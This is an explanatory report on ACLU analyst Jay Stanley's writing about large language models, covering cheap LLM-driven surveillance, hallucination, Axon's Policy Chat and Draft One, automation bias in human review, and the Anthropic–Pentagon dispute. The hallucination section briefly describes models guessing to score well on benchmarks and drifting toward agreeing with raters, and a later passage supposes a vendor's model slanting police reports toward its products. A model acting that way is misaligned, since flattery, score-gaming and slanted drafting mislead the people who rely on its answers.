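# Jay Stanley on generative AI, large language models and civil liberties

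## Who Jay Stanley is and what he has written about language models

Jay Stanley is a senior policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US organisation that litigates and campaigns over constitutional rights. He also edits Free Future, its blog on emerging technology. Since 2023 he has written there about large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He writes about how they could be used for surveillance, how far anyone should rely on them, who sees the data users give them, and who gains power from them.

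Stanley works in the ACLU's Speech, Privacy, and Technology Project, which Esha Bhandari directs. The project goes to court and lobbies for free expression and privacy, according to the ACLU's *Civil Rights in the Digital Age* (2026). Before he joined the ACLU, according to an older ACLU biography, he analysed technology for the research firm Forrester, edited US politics coverage for Facts on File's news digest, and ran the national newswire at Medialink. He also has a master's degree in American history. Language models are a fairly small part of what he writes about. Of the ten most recent posts on his ACLU page, from late June to late August 2026, four are about drones, three about licence plate readers and one about LLMs.

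### Which texts are his

Posts on the ACLU's blog Free Future are not all by Stanley. The launch announcement promised posts by staff and guests, including some with whom the organisation disagrees. For instance, Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a senior staff technologist at the ACLU, wrote a December 2025 article on AI in secure messaging, as his own site confirms. It argues that Meta cannot guarantee the confidentiality of WhatsApp messages once its servers run AI on them. Stanley also does not speak for the ACLU on every AI question. When the organisation opposed a Senate provision in September 2026 that would let companies seek waivers from financial rules for AI test projects, its spokesperson was Jina John, its senior policy counsel on AI.

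Stanley is the sole author of these pieces, except for the one that names Gillmor:

- 19 April 2023: *Will ChatGPT Revolutionize Surveillance?*, on LLMs as readers of other people's communications, with a small trial of ChatGPT.
- 10 December 2024: *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a six-page white paper, with a blog post announcing it the same day.
- 24 December 2024: *Attempts at a Technological Solution to Disinformation Will Do More Harm Than Good*, written with Gillmor, against content authentication, the use of cryptographic signatures to record where a photo or video came from and how someone edited it.
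- 21 March 2025: *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, on vision language models (VLMs), which take in both images and ordinary language and so can describe or search video on request.
- 14 August 2025: *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, the first of four posts on LLMs and power, on whether the technology favours central control.
- 20 August 2025: *Will Giant Companies Always Have a Monopoly on Top AI Models?*, the second, on what it takes to train a model.
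- 25 August 2025: *What's the Future of AI Language Models as a Decentralized Technology?*, the third, on models that run on a user's own device.
- 9 September 2025: *Open vs. Closed*, the fourth, on how much of a model its developer publishes.
- 1 December 2025: *Another Police Use of AI*, on Policy Chat, a product of the police technology company Axon that answers officers' questions about their department's rules.
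- 2 December 2025: *The AI Trapdoor Lying in Wait for Workers*, on why people who are supposed to check an LLM's output often will not.
- 19 May 2026: *Studies Question Value of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, on research by criminologists.
- 28 August 2026: *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, on the reasons a vendor might have to slant the text its software drafts.

The white paper and the piece on content authentication state the position of the ACLU as an organisation. In the latter, Gillmor and Stanley write that the ACLU "is not convinced". The four posts on power are much more exploratory. Stanley writes them in the first person and says that he is relying on what experts have told the public.

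### How a language model produces text, and why it can be wrong

Stanley gives his fullest explanation of the technology in the second of those posts, with the caveat "as best I understand this fast-moving science". Developers first collect an enormous body of text. In pre-training, they run it through thousands of processors, and the program repeatedly predicts the next token, roughly a word or part of a word. This produces a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, which record how strongly tokens go together. In the third post Stanley illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "That movie was really ____". A model might assign a 30% chance to "amazing", 28% to "terrible" and 3% to "disappointing". To write, the program picks a token from such a list, adds it to the text and calculates a new list for the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete.

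A second stage, post-training, turns this raw predictor into a product. Developers train the model on selected examples from a field such as law or medicine, or have people rate its answers with a thumbs up or down. They can also train it on mathematics or programming problems with checkable answers, which has produced models that write out intermediate steps before answering. The weights stay fixed after training, so the model gets new information only from the text that a user or another program supplies with the question.

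This procedure doesn't require the program to check whether a sentence is true. When thousands of documents repeat a fact, the likely continuation is usually correct. But the training text may offer no pattern for an obscure person's birthday, and the program can still produce a plausible date. When a model makes up a false statement and presents it as fact, researchers call it a hallucination.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) treat hallucination as a classification problem, in which statistical pressure alone will produce errors when nothing in training separates false statements from true ones. They also explain why the errors persist. Most tests of language models give credit for a right answer but none for admitting ignorance. Suppose a right answer scores one point, while a wrong answer and a blank both score zero. A guess with a 20% chance of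 being right then scores 0.2 points on average, more than a blank. If a wrong answer lost a quarter of a point, the same guess would average zero (0.2 minus 0.8 × 0.25), and there would be no incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main benchmarks rescored.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) offers other explanations for hallucination. It cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no LLM can be free of hallucination across all possible inputs, though the proof sets no minimum on how often a model errs on the questions people actually ask. The paper also points to post-training, where human raters prefer answers that agree with them, so a model rewarded by those raters may drift towards agreement at the expense of accuracy. But it also cites evidence that larger models are reasonably good at estimating whether their own answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false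 questions are right. If so, part of the problem is what developers reward, and better scoring could reduce it.

Stanley's account of why LLMs make errors has changed somewhat. In April 2023 he wrote that they string words together in patterns and lack "a mental model of the world", and he expected big errors for that reason. In August 2025 he warned readers not to dismiss the technology as a mere "word prediction machine", citing emergence, in which simple rules repeated many times produce complex behaviour. For example, simulated birds form a realistic flock by following two or three rules about their neighbours. In December 2025 he still called the models "quirky and unreliable".

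Current tests are consistent with both halves of that view. *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, measures factual recall and hallucination across economically relevant fields. The most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, answers 68% of the questions correctly. The remaining 32% are not all hallucinations, because a model can also decline to answer, and the benchmark tracks hallucination separately. But the questions are hard and the model has no document to consult, so the score does not predict how often the model would garble a police manual or a recorded conversation.

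### The principles he applies, and whom they bind

Stanley judges LLMs by principles much older than the technology. Most of these principles are based on constitutional limits that apply to government but not to private companies, though much of what worries him is private conduct.

Stanley writes that the government generally may not monitor private communications without a warrant, a requirement that comes from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution. Wiretap law also forbids companies and individuals to monitor them. He then lists large exceptions. The National Security Agency collects communications in bulk, including those of Americans. The ACLU considers this unconstitutional, but courts had dismissed its challenges on secrecy grounds. Employers monitor what workers do on company devices, prisons monitor inmates' calls, and call centres record their customers. Agencies and employers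 can also read public social media posts.

Faiza Patel has since applied the same worry to LLMs in national security work. In *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026), Patel argues that using LLMs in this work erodes the rules meant to protect Americans. *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) covers the Pentagon's access to commercial LLMs and the gap in warrant protection for data the government buys.

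The First Amendment gives free expression legal protection, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* describes it as a "bulwark against government censorship". Stanley uses the idea of free expression more broadly, as something worth protecting no matter who threatens it. He worries about chilling effects, in which people hold back lawful speech or conduct because they think someone is watching. An employer's monitoring can cause these as easily as a police department's. Gillmor and Stanley object to content authentication partly because a few software companies could end up deciding whose footage counts as trustworthy, and nobody could sue a company like Adobe under the First Amendment for doing that.

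Due process, the guarantee of fair procedure before the state takes away someone's liberty or property, likewise binds police, prosecutors and courts. Stanley's objection to AI-drafted police reports rests on it, because those reports can influence whether a person goes to prison. The company that sells the software has no constitutional duty to give the defendant due process, nor does a private employer have one to a worker it dismisses because a program flagged an email. Any protection for the worker has to come from contracts or employment law.

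Transparency is the principle with the least legal support. Public records laws let outsiders demand documents from government agencies, and Stanley recounts that the ACLU of Northern California obtained more than 1,800 pages about licence plate scanning by suing under such a law. It is much harder to find out which model a vendor chose and what instructions it gave that model. No general law yet requires most of the openness Stanley asks of AI companies.

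The Constitution's equal protection clause requires government to treat people equally, and civil rights statutes extend that duty to private employers, landlords and lenders, but neither covers every situation. Stanley imagines "alert me if a Black man enters the neighborhood" as one instruction that a camera with a VLM might accept. A police department that gave that instruction would invite a constitutional challenge, but a homeowner who gave it would not.

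Stanley repeatedly asks legislators to create new rights, because there is no existing right to enforce against much of the conduct he describes. He ends his 2023 post on ChatGPT with a call for better privacy laws, and in his 2025 post on video he asks for guardrails on whoever deploys the cameras.

### What language models add to older problems

Civil liberties groups were arguing about automated decisions long before ChatGPT. In the August 2025 post that opens the series on power, Stanley lists the existing disputes over transparency, the make-up of training data, bias, automated decision-making, inappropriate uses and due process. He writes that many of these are much the same whether the algorithm is a neural network or "a formula in a spreadsheet". He then describes four ways LLMs make them worse.

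The first is opacity. An expert can read a spreadsheet formula and say why it produced a score, but an LLM's behaviour depends on as many as trillions of numbers, called weights, and the same request can yield different answers. Publishing the weights lets outsiders run tests, but Stanley considers these systems "unpredictable and inscrutable in the best of circumstances".

Training data is also harder to evaluate. Developers start with nearly the whole public internet and add books, images and sometimes material that nobody else has, such as the X posts used to train Elon Musk's model Grok. Even the Chinese company DeepSeek, which published its model's weights and described its methods in detail, did not release its training data. Without that data, someone who finds a bias in a model can demonstrate it but cannot trace it to a source.

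Stanley's third point is that more people are probably tempted to hand decisions to LLMs because they seem more intelligent than earlier software, while their biases "remain at least as strong as in other forms of AI". He supports the claim about temptation with cases in later posts, including Policy Chat, but cites no measurement comparing the biases of LLMs with those of other AI.

The last item is surveillance. Stanley writes that LLMs "appear to be supercharging" the use of AI to monitor communications and video. He had already argued this at length in April 2023 for text and speech and in March 2025 for cameras.

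Stanley also says that LLMs may influence how people express themselves and even how they think, because people now learn from the models and write with them. Older software rarely had this effect. This concern leads him from the older disputes over particular uses to the question of who controls the models.

### The evidence behind the arguments

Stanley supports his claims in three ways. He has run a small trial of ChatGPT and used rough price calculations, one of them by the technologist Simon Willison, to show how cheap automated monitoring has become. He looks at products on sale and how people use them, comparing Axon's advertising with its disclaimers and talking to a former police commander. He also analyses where the technology is heading, relying mostly on the published views of people who build or follow it.

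None of this is systematic measurement. Stanley calls the trial "rudimentary", and it included no comparison with keyword searches or human reviewers. The product posts rely largely on what a vendor chose to say in public, and the posts on power offer informed judgement about a field that keeps changing. The controlled results in his writing come from other people's research. In the study he discusses in the May 2026 post, for example, 92 senior officers rated police reports without knowing which ones AI had helped to draft.

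## A small trial of ChatGPT and the case about mass surveillance

Stanley was more interested in ChatGPT's ability to read than in what it might write. Most public worry in early 2023 was about the latter, such as disinformation or false statements about real people. He reasoned that a program that can answer a complicated question can probably also understand a wiretapped conversation and pick out the parts an investigator would want. He tested this on ChatGPT and published the results that April.

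### The trial

Stanley first asked ChatGPT how suspicious someone is who says "I really hate the president." ChatGPT replied that disliking a politician is a normal part of political life, and that the remark might be a concern if specific and credible threats came with it. He thought this was a decent answer. He then asked for a table scoring other statements for suspiciousness from 1 to 10, which ChatGPT produced with some caveats.

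In a syndicated column a few days later, Stanley reported that "I need to research ways to murder people" got a score of 9, which fell to 3 when he added that the research was for a mystery book. A statement about buying fertilizer yesterday and renting a truck today got a 7.

Stanley also ran a set of published letters to the editor through ChatGPT, asking how positive each one was towards Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked National Security Agency (NSA) documents in 2013. He found the ratings "quite accurate", but doesn't report how many letters there were or how he checked the ratings. This test is probably more informative than the one on suspicion scores, because most readers can tell whether a letter praises Snowden, while nobody can look up the correct suspicion score for a sentence about fertilizer. It also sorts people by political opinion, and Stanley suggests that an employer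 could apply the same instruction to its staff.

The last statement on his list was a real tweet from 2012 by Leigh Van Bryan, a 26-year-old British man. He was writing about an upcoming trip to Los Angeles and used "destroy" as slang for partying. Homeland Security officers detained him and a friend when they landed, jailed them for 12 hours and refused them entry to the country. Van Bryan had also joked about digging up Marilyn Monroe, a line from the TV comedy *Family Guy*, so the officers searched the pair's suitcases for shovels. Stanley includes the case, which involved no language model, to concede that human monitors can be just as obtuse as software.

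The trial shows that a general-purpose chatbot would do this kind of work on request, without special training, which is enough to support Stanley's prediction that institutions would try it. The trial can't establish an error rate, because he used a short list of statements without saying who was speaking or to whom.

Stanley also claims slightly more than the published scores support. He writes that the experiment shows LLMs are likely to rate innocent statements as highly suspicious when they involve fiction, sarcasm, exaggeration or metaphor. But mentioning a mystery book lowered the murder score from 9 to 3, which suggests that ChatGPT did take the fiction into account. The fertilizer score fits his claim better. The harm either score would do depends on where the user sets the cutoff. A system that reported everything scoring 7 or more would report the person with the truck but not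 the novelist, while one with a cutoff of 3 would report both.

ChatGPT in April 2023 was also much weaker than the models on sale now, so its scores are poor evidence of how a current model would rate the same sentences. Stanley's explanation of the errors, that such systems have no mental model of the world, is a poor guide to current models for the same reason. He wrote that longer statements would need more extensive experiments. A useful experiment would have a current model, a keyword filter and a human reviewer each screen several thousand real messages, including jokes, song lyrics and threats with known outcomes, and would count the false alarms and misses for each. Benchmarks of factual recall, such as the one from Artificial Analysis, don't measure this skill.

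### The argument from scale

In 2023 much automated monitoring still relied on keyword searches. The simplest kind flags every message that contains a listed word. More elaborate versions look for several words or their synonyms close together. An LLM can read a whole sentence in context, so one might expect it to flag fewer innocent people.

Stanley doubts that an LLM would necessarily make fewer errors than a keyword filter. It may well ignore a harmless use of a word that a filter would catch, but it may also flag words that no filter would list. "Fertilizer" and "truck" are mundane words, but an LLM may flag them because its training text links fertilizer to truck bombs. The same text may also link certain political views to bombings. He concludes that the errors may become more sophisticated without becoming rarer. Reviewers may also take a warning more seriously when it comes from a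 system that seems to understand what it reads, and may open an investigation because of it.

Stanley acknowledges that this part of his argument is a guess about error rates, and the rest doesn't depend on it. Human reviewers are expensive and easily bored, especially when they have to search masses of ordinary messages for something very rare. An LLM removes most of that cost. Organisations that already monitor people can therefore read more, and those that never considered it can start. He imagines a company that first scans its employees' posts for anything that could damage its reputation, and later for signs that someone is thinking of leaving.

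To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agency runs a keyword filter over 1 million messages and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones, or about 10,000 messages. The agency then switches to an LLM with a false alarm rate of only 0.1%. Because the LLM is so cheap to run, the agency uses it on 100 million messages and gets about 100,000 false alarms. Ten times as many innocent messages are flagged, even though the false alarm rate fell by a factor of ten. False alarms increase whenever the volume of monitoring grows by a larger factor than the false alarm rate falls.

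A defender of the monitoring could use the same numbers. Suppose 10 in every million messages contain a real threat and both systems catch all of them. The keyword filter finds 10 threats among roughly 10,000 flagged messages, or one in a thousand. The LLM finds 1,000 threats among about 101,000, or one in a hundred. An agency responsible for preventing attacks would regard this as a great success, since the LLM finds a hundred times as many threats and each of its warnings is ten times as likely to be right. This is a serious argument, and it becomes stronger as the error rate falls.

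Stanley replies that the harm lies mainly in the amount of monitoring. He argues that more surveillance will mean more misunderstandings in total, however capable the models become. People will hear about these misunderstandings, and about the successes too, and some will start to watch what they write. This chilling effect would reach even people whom no system ever flags. He does not measure the effect, and its size is one of the two main uncertainties in his case. The other is whether the volume of monitoring will grow faster than accuracy improves, which depends on how institutions choose to use a cheaper tool.

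In *AI and Spying*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) distinguishes surveillance from spying. A private detective hired for surveillance reports where someone went, whom they met and what they bought, while one hired to spy reports what they said. Schneier writes that surveillance was expensive and slow before the internet because somebody had to follow the person around. In these terms, the 2023 post is about spying becoming cheap.

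### Cameras that take instructions in plain language

In March 2025 Stanley extended the argument to video. The ACLU had published a report in 2019 on video analytics, software that examines live footage and alerts someone when it detects a set condition. By 2025 most commercial surveillance cameras included some version of it. Older programs recognise only the objects developers trained them on, typically with very large numbers of labelled pictures, and often perform worse than advertised.

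Vision language models (VLMs) combine image recognition with the general knowledge that a language model picks up from text. In Stanley's example, an older program needs pictures of zebras before it can identify one, but a VLM might not need any because its training text describes a zebra as something like a horse with stripes. VLMs also seem better at interpreting a whole scene, and they will generate judgments about a person's emotional state or even social class.

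They are also easier to use. Instead of choosing from a menu of objects, a camera's owner can type an instruction such as "text me if the dog jumps on the couch", or ask for an alert when someone is "behaving suspiciously". The second instruction leaves the model to judge what counts as suspicious, as Stanley had asked ChatGPT to do with sentences.

Stanley cites Simon Willison, who calculated in December 2024 that having a Google Gemini model analyse all 68,000 pictures in his photo library would cost $1.68. Stanley puts the price of analysing video at about 10 cents an hour. At that rate, analysing the video from one camera running day and night would cost about $876 a year. A guard on an assumed wage of $15 an hour would cost about $131,000 for the same hours, but could watch several screens.

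These early 2025 prices cover only the model, not the camera or the network. They support his claim that such analysis would spread well beyond a few large technology companies. But a city with 10,000 cameras would still have paid nearly $9 million a year to analyse everything, so it would have had a reason to be selective.

The models were also unreliable. IPVM, a firm that tests surveillance equipment, tried one company's new product and found some results extremely impressive and others extremely bad. Stanley also quotes researchers who found that most VLMs had trouble counting objects and judging their relative positions. He worries that a system that is right often enough for people to stop checking it could lead to false accusations, and that one that works really well would let its owner collect more about everyone and enforce more rules, including petty ones at work.

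### What agencies and companies have done since

Companies began using LLMs for monitoring within months of the first post. At a security conference in Paris in late 2023, the surveillance firm Social Links fed ChatGPT online posts about a controversy in Spain. ChatGPT rated each post as positive, negative or neutral, and the results appeared on an interactive graph, Gizmodo reported. Stanley had done something very similar with the Snowden letters. According to a news report on the research blog beSpacific, the firm claimed more than 500 customers. In the same report, Stanley predicted that individuals would be monitored on a scale that human monitors could never match.

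The best public record of what the US government does with AI is the inventory of uses that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) must publish each year. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that the January 2026 edition lists more than 200 active uses, nearly 37% more than in July 2025. Law enforcement is the largest category, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

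Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has several entries that involve generative AI. FedScoop notes that some are for office work, such as a tool that scores job applicants' resumes with OpenAI's GPT-4 and a coding assistant from the data analysis company Palantir. Two others, also in Palantir software, use LLMs to process information about people whom ICE might investigate or deport. One, DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, began operating in May 2025. When someone submits a tip online, a commercial LLM writes a short summary in English and recommends a category from a fixed list. Analysts can read the summary before they look at the tip. In the other, which DHS dates to June 2025, an LLM helps officers who carry out deportations by extracting addresses from criminal records and warrants.

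People choose to send tips to ICE, and the criminal records already belong to the state, so neither use is eavesdropping. But the tip system uses an LLM to read accusations against named people and help decide which ones analysts see as urgent. DHS classes the system as "not high-impact", so it is exempt from the stricter risk checks.

Another item in the inventory, DHS's *Open Source and Social Media Analysis*, is closer to Stanley's subject but may not involve an LLM. Customs and Border Protection uses the tool to search social media for security threats and for reasons to refuse someone entry. DHS describes the technology as natural language processing, a broad term for software that handles text, and doesn't list it as generative AI. An officer reviews what the tool finds. DHS presents speed as the benefit because staff could not get through so much material themselves, and Stanley worries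 about it for the same reason.

The clearest case of a US agency using an LLM to sort people's messages involved federal workers. In early 2025 the administration sent them an email titled "Fork in the Road", which offered them the chance to resign. According to *Wired*, as quoted in Revolving Door Project's *Tracking Uses of AI in the Trump Administration* (2026), affiliates of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency used Meta's Llama 2 model to review and classify the replies. The quoted passage shows only that the model classified replies to the email, though the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, describes this as a search for disloyalty.

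The same tracker lists "Catch and Revoke", a State Department programme that uses AI to search the social media of foreign nationals for grounds to cancel their visas. The tracker doesn't identify the kind of AI. It also cites a *Guardian* report that surveillance technology contracts at ICE and Customs and Border Protection doubled to $310 million in 2025 and reached $513 million in 2026. These totals cover everything from phone-hacking equipment to face recognition, so they don't show how much of the growth LLMs caused.

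The newest evidence dates from December 2026. *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (Wilkins, 2026) describes documents that the *Christian Science Monitor* and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley examined. ICE plans to watch "all social media activities" in real time on platforms from Facebook to Pinterest, and it has sought contractors to write daily reports summarising negative references to it. *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that contractors may also build profiles of users that include their locations and deleted messages. ICE says it wants to identify threats to its operations. Jeramie Scott, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, says in EPIC's *Inside ICE’s plan to monitor ‘all social media activities’* that the agency appears to be using threats as an excuse to pursue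 its critics.

Neither Wilkins nor Maxwell mentions LLMs, but it would be surprising if the contractors summarised a day's criticism across a dozen platforms by hand. A few years ago, that would have needed a roomful of readers. If the plan goes ahead, it will be the closest match yet to what Stanley described in 2023, because it targets lawful opinion in enormous volume.

Much less is public about intelligence work. In 2023 Stanley wrote that nobody outside the NSA knew how sophisticated its automated monitoring was. His ACLU colleagues Rather and Toomey later explained why the organisation was suing to obtain the NSA's internal studies of AI. The agency had said it used AI to gather information on foreign governments and to help process human language, but had not released any of the studies, even in redacted form.

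### Anthropic, the Pentagon and "any lawful use"

In 2026 a dispute over whether the military could use an LLM for mass surveillance went to court. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events, drawing on the court's opinion. In January Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that its AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered that Claude be removed within 180 days.

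Anthropic sued, and on 16 March the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) asked to file a supporting brief in their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). Other ACLU lawyers wrote it, but they make Stanley's argument from scale more specifically. They argue that "lawful" is a weak limit because so much surveillance is already lawful, or at least the government says it is.

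The main example is purchased data. Phone apps collect people's locations, and brokers buy the records and sell them. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what the government can demand from communications providers, but it doesn't cover purchases from brokers. The Defense Intelligence Agency has bought location data from phones in the United States, and its staff needed only internal approval to search it. Other parts of the Pentagon have bought records that can reveal people's web browsing.

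Phone location files may have no names attached, and analysts used to need weeks or months to get through one. The ACLU and CDT argue that AI can match devices to people very quickly. LLMs can also combine location records, browsing history and social media posts into an account of where a person works and worships and what they say online. The brief documents the data purchases thoroughly but is less specific about the AI, which it mostly calls "AI tools". It describes what LLMs could do with purchased data and why an agency might use them, but doesn't identify an agency that has done so. The brief also notes reporting that Anthropic had not objected to its models being used on foreign intelligence intercepts, which can include Americans' messages, so even Anthropic's restriction was narrower than the phrase "mass surveillance" might suggest.

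The courts have split. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government in a separate case, finding that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising them. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations, and rejected the company's free speech claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat a contractor's open enforcement of its own restrictions as a supply chain risk.

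On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant one, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling concerns what the Pentagon may refuse to buy, not whether mass surveillance with an LLM would be legal. But while it stands, a company that bans such surveillance in its contracts risks losing the Pentagon's business.

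### The remedy

That makes company policy a fragile safeguard, and Stanley has never relied on it. His 2023 call for better privacy laws applied whether the machines performed well or badly. This follows from the argument about scale, because a better model would reduce errors, but if the main problem is how much gets read and by whom, only a limit on the reading will help. The guardrails Stanley wants for cameras are the ones the ACLU recommended in its 2019 report.

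The ACLU supports the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, a bipartisan bill that would stop the government from buying data it would otherwise need a warrant to get. The bill would close the gap that the court brief describes. It would do much less about ICE reading public posts, which requires no warrant. It also would not affect a company that runs an LLM over its employees' posts to find out who is planning to leave, and Stanley's 2023 post proposes no particular law for that use.

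## Products in use and whether errors and fakes get caught

When an agency uses an LLM to monitor people, the LLM's errors mostly hurt those people. In December 2025 Stanley discussed a different group, workers whose employers give them an LLM and expect them to catch its mistakes. One of his main examples was Policy Chat, Axon's product for police officers.

### Policy Chat

Axon's Policy Chat lets police officers type or speak a question about department policy, such as what to do after stopping a car with diplomatic plates, instead of searching a long manual. New York's runs to more than 2,000 pages. The software uses retrieval-augmented generation. It searches the policies the department has uploaded to Axon for relevant passages, then passes them and the question to an LLM, which writes a short answer. According to Axon's *Policy Chat*, each answer links to the relevant section, and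 the software tells the officer if the documents don't cover the question.

This reduces hallucination, because the model no longer has to rely on patterns from its training. But errors can enter at either step. For example, one section of a manual might allow car chases after violent felonies, while another, 80 pages later, forbids them near schools. If the search finds only the first section, the LLM may summarise it perfectly and still give the wrong answer to an officer near a school. The link would then lead to a genuine passage that seems to confirm the mistake.

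In its marketing, Axon promises reliable guidance within seconds and cites an independent study in which Policy Chat returned answers 44% faster than traditional policy services. That figure doesn't measure how many answers were wrong or how often officers opened the link.

Axon makes officers responsible for reviewing Policy Chat's answers and consulting the original policy when they make decisions. It also says the product is not for emergencies, legal advice, formal training or high-risk decisions. Yet it recommends Policy Chat for officers responding to a call and for training new recruits. In his ACLU post on Policy Chat, Stanley accuses Axon of "talking out of both sides of its mouth". The company advertises the time officers will save, then tells them always to verify the answer, which uses up some of that time.

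A former police commander told Stanley that officers would neglect their training if they could ask the AI. He also said that patrol officers in his department needed only about 35 policies, and Stanley thinks they should know those by heart. Still, he considers Policy Chat less worrying than software that drafts police reports.

### The trapdoor

A day later Stanley widened the argument to other kinds of work, including medicine, finance and law. LLMs sound intelligent and may be right often enough that people stop checking them, a warning he had also given about cameras. He compares skipping the checks to cutting across a lawn, as pedestrians do when the paved route is slightly longer. Signs and fences often fail to stop them, and he thinks employers should expect the same of an instruction to check everything. He also draws on a theory from psychology that people have a fast, intuitive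 way of thinking and a slower, deliberate one. A worker may know that LLMs make things up and still trust a fluent answer during a busy shift.

Employers can add to the problem by expecting faster work. If a law firm assumes that a brief now takes half as long, its lawyers lose the time they need to check the citations. Stanley compares this to a factory owner who speeds up the assembly line while telling workers to be careful. When something goes wrong, the employer and the vendor can both say they told the worker to verify the output, and the worker gets the blame. The Colorado Springs Police Department, for instance, requires staff who use AI to ensure that the resulting work is accurate and thorough. This rule is reasonable, but a department can write it without paying for the extra time officers would need to check.

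Stanley still holds workers responsible for checking what AI produces. He tells police officers that they "really, really need to check its work", because a mistake could send an innocent person to prison.

### The B-17 levers

Stanley's main historical example comes from the Second World War, when, he writes, the United States lost over 400 B-17 bombers in nearly identical crash landings. Investigators blamed the pilots. Then a psychologist noticed that the levers for the landing gear and the wing flaps looked the same and were close together. Giving the two handles different shapes almost eliminated the problem.

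Histories of human factors research, the study of how people use equipment, support the outline of this story. Roscoe (1997) writes in *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* that in 1943 Alphonse Chapanis investigated why crews of P-47s, B-17s and B-25s often retracted the wheels instead of the flaps after landing. Crews of the C-47, whose two controls were further apart and worked differently, never made this mistake. The wartime fix was to put a small rubber-tyred wheel on the end of one control and a wedge on the other, and crews of the modified planes stopped making it.

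The figure of 400 has much weaker support. Roscoe gives no count, and he describes accidents in three types of aircraft, all after landing. He also wrote largely from memory and correspondence. The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022) describes the B-17 as especially prone to these crashes. But in an online discussion among aviation hobbyists, *B-17 crashes due to confusing controls*, one contributor who had studied cockpit drawings argues that the B-17s in combat by 1943 no longer had the fault. A forum post is weak evidence, but it is another reason not to repeat the number.

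The principle still holds without it. *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design* (Fitts, 1949) describes research showing that distinctively shaped knobs reduced confusion when operators switched between control layouts. People could identify eleven of the shapes by touch with practically no errors, even in gloves.

The lesson for LLMs is less clear. The Army changed the handles and kept flying the bombers, so the case seems to favour redesigning a product over banning it. But a false sentence from an LLM reads just like a true one, so users have no cue like the wheel and wedge shapes that pilots could tell apart by touch. Axon has tried a rough equivalent in Draft One, its police report software, which can insert nonsense into a draft that the officer has to find. Stanley says that Axon's safeguards are of doubtful value and that departments often don't use them.

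Another remark by Roscoe supports Stanley more than the levers do. Roscoe notes that people are bad at keeping watch, so modern designers prefer to have machines monitor people. Human review of an LLM's output gives the monitoring back to people.

### Police reports and tests of human review

In his 2024 white paper, Stanley concludes that police departments should not let officers draft reports with AI, because of its errors, bias and lack of transparency, and because it may affect an officer's memory. In a May 2026 post for the ACLU, he adds that the benefits may be illusory, because one study found that Axon's Draft One saved no time, although Axon says it cuts report time by half or more. In August 2026 he pointed out that a vendor could train its model to favour its other products, for example by leaving licence plate readers out of reports or describing a Taser's use in a flattering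 way. He doubts that any vendor does so yet.

The May post describes a blind study in which 92 senior officers rated 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. They rated those 20 lower for accuracy, enough to move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. The officers who filed the reports had presumably reviewed the AI drafts first, but they may not have removed whatever the raters disliked.

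This result needs some caution because the ratings measure how accurate a report seemed, which may differ from how accurate it was. Accuracy was also one of five qualities the raters scored, and its p-value was 0.038, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If AI made no difference and the five tests were independent, there would be a 23% chance of at least one result below 0.05 (1 minus 0.95 to the fifth power).

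Experiments in other professions have tested more directly whether people catch an AI's errors. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists got about 80% right when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The same year, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a business problem on which GPT-4 tended to give misleading answers. About 84% of those working without the model solved it, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used it.

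Both experiments support Stanley's claim that capable people accept wrong answers from a machine. But they used cases where the machine was wrong, so they don't show that people do worse overall with its help. Better models could reduce the total number of errors even if people become careless. Suppose one model gets 50 of every 1,000 reports wrong and officers catch 60% of those, which leaves 20 bad reports. A better model gets 10 wrong, and officers who have come to trust it catch only one of them, which leaves 9. The people in those 9 reports may be less likely to have the error noticed, but fewer people are affected. To show that AI makes things worse, Stanley would also need to know how many errors officers make when they write reports without it.

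### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

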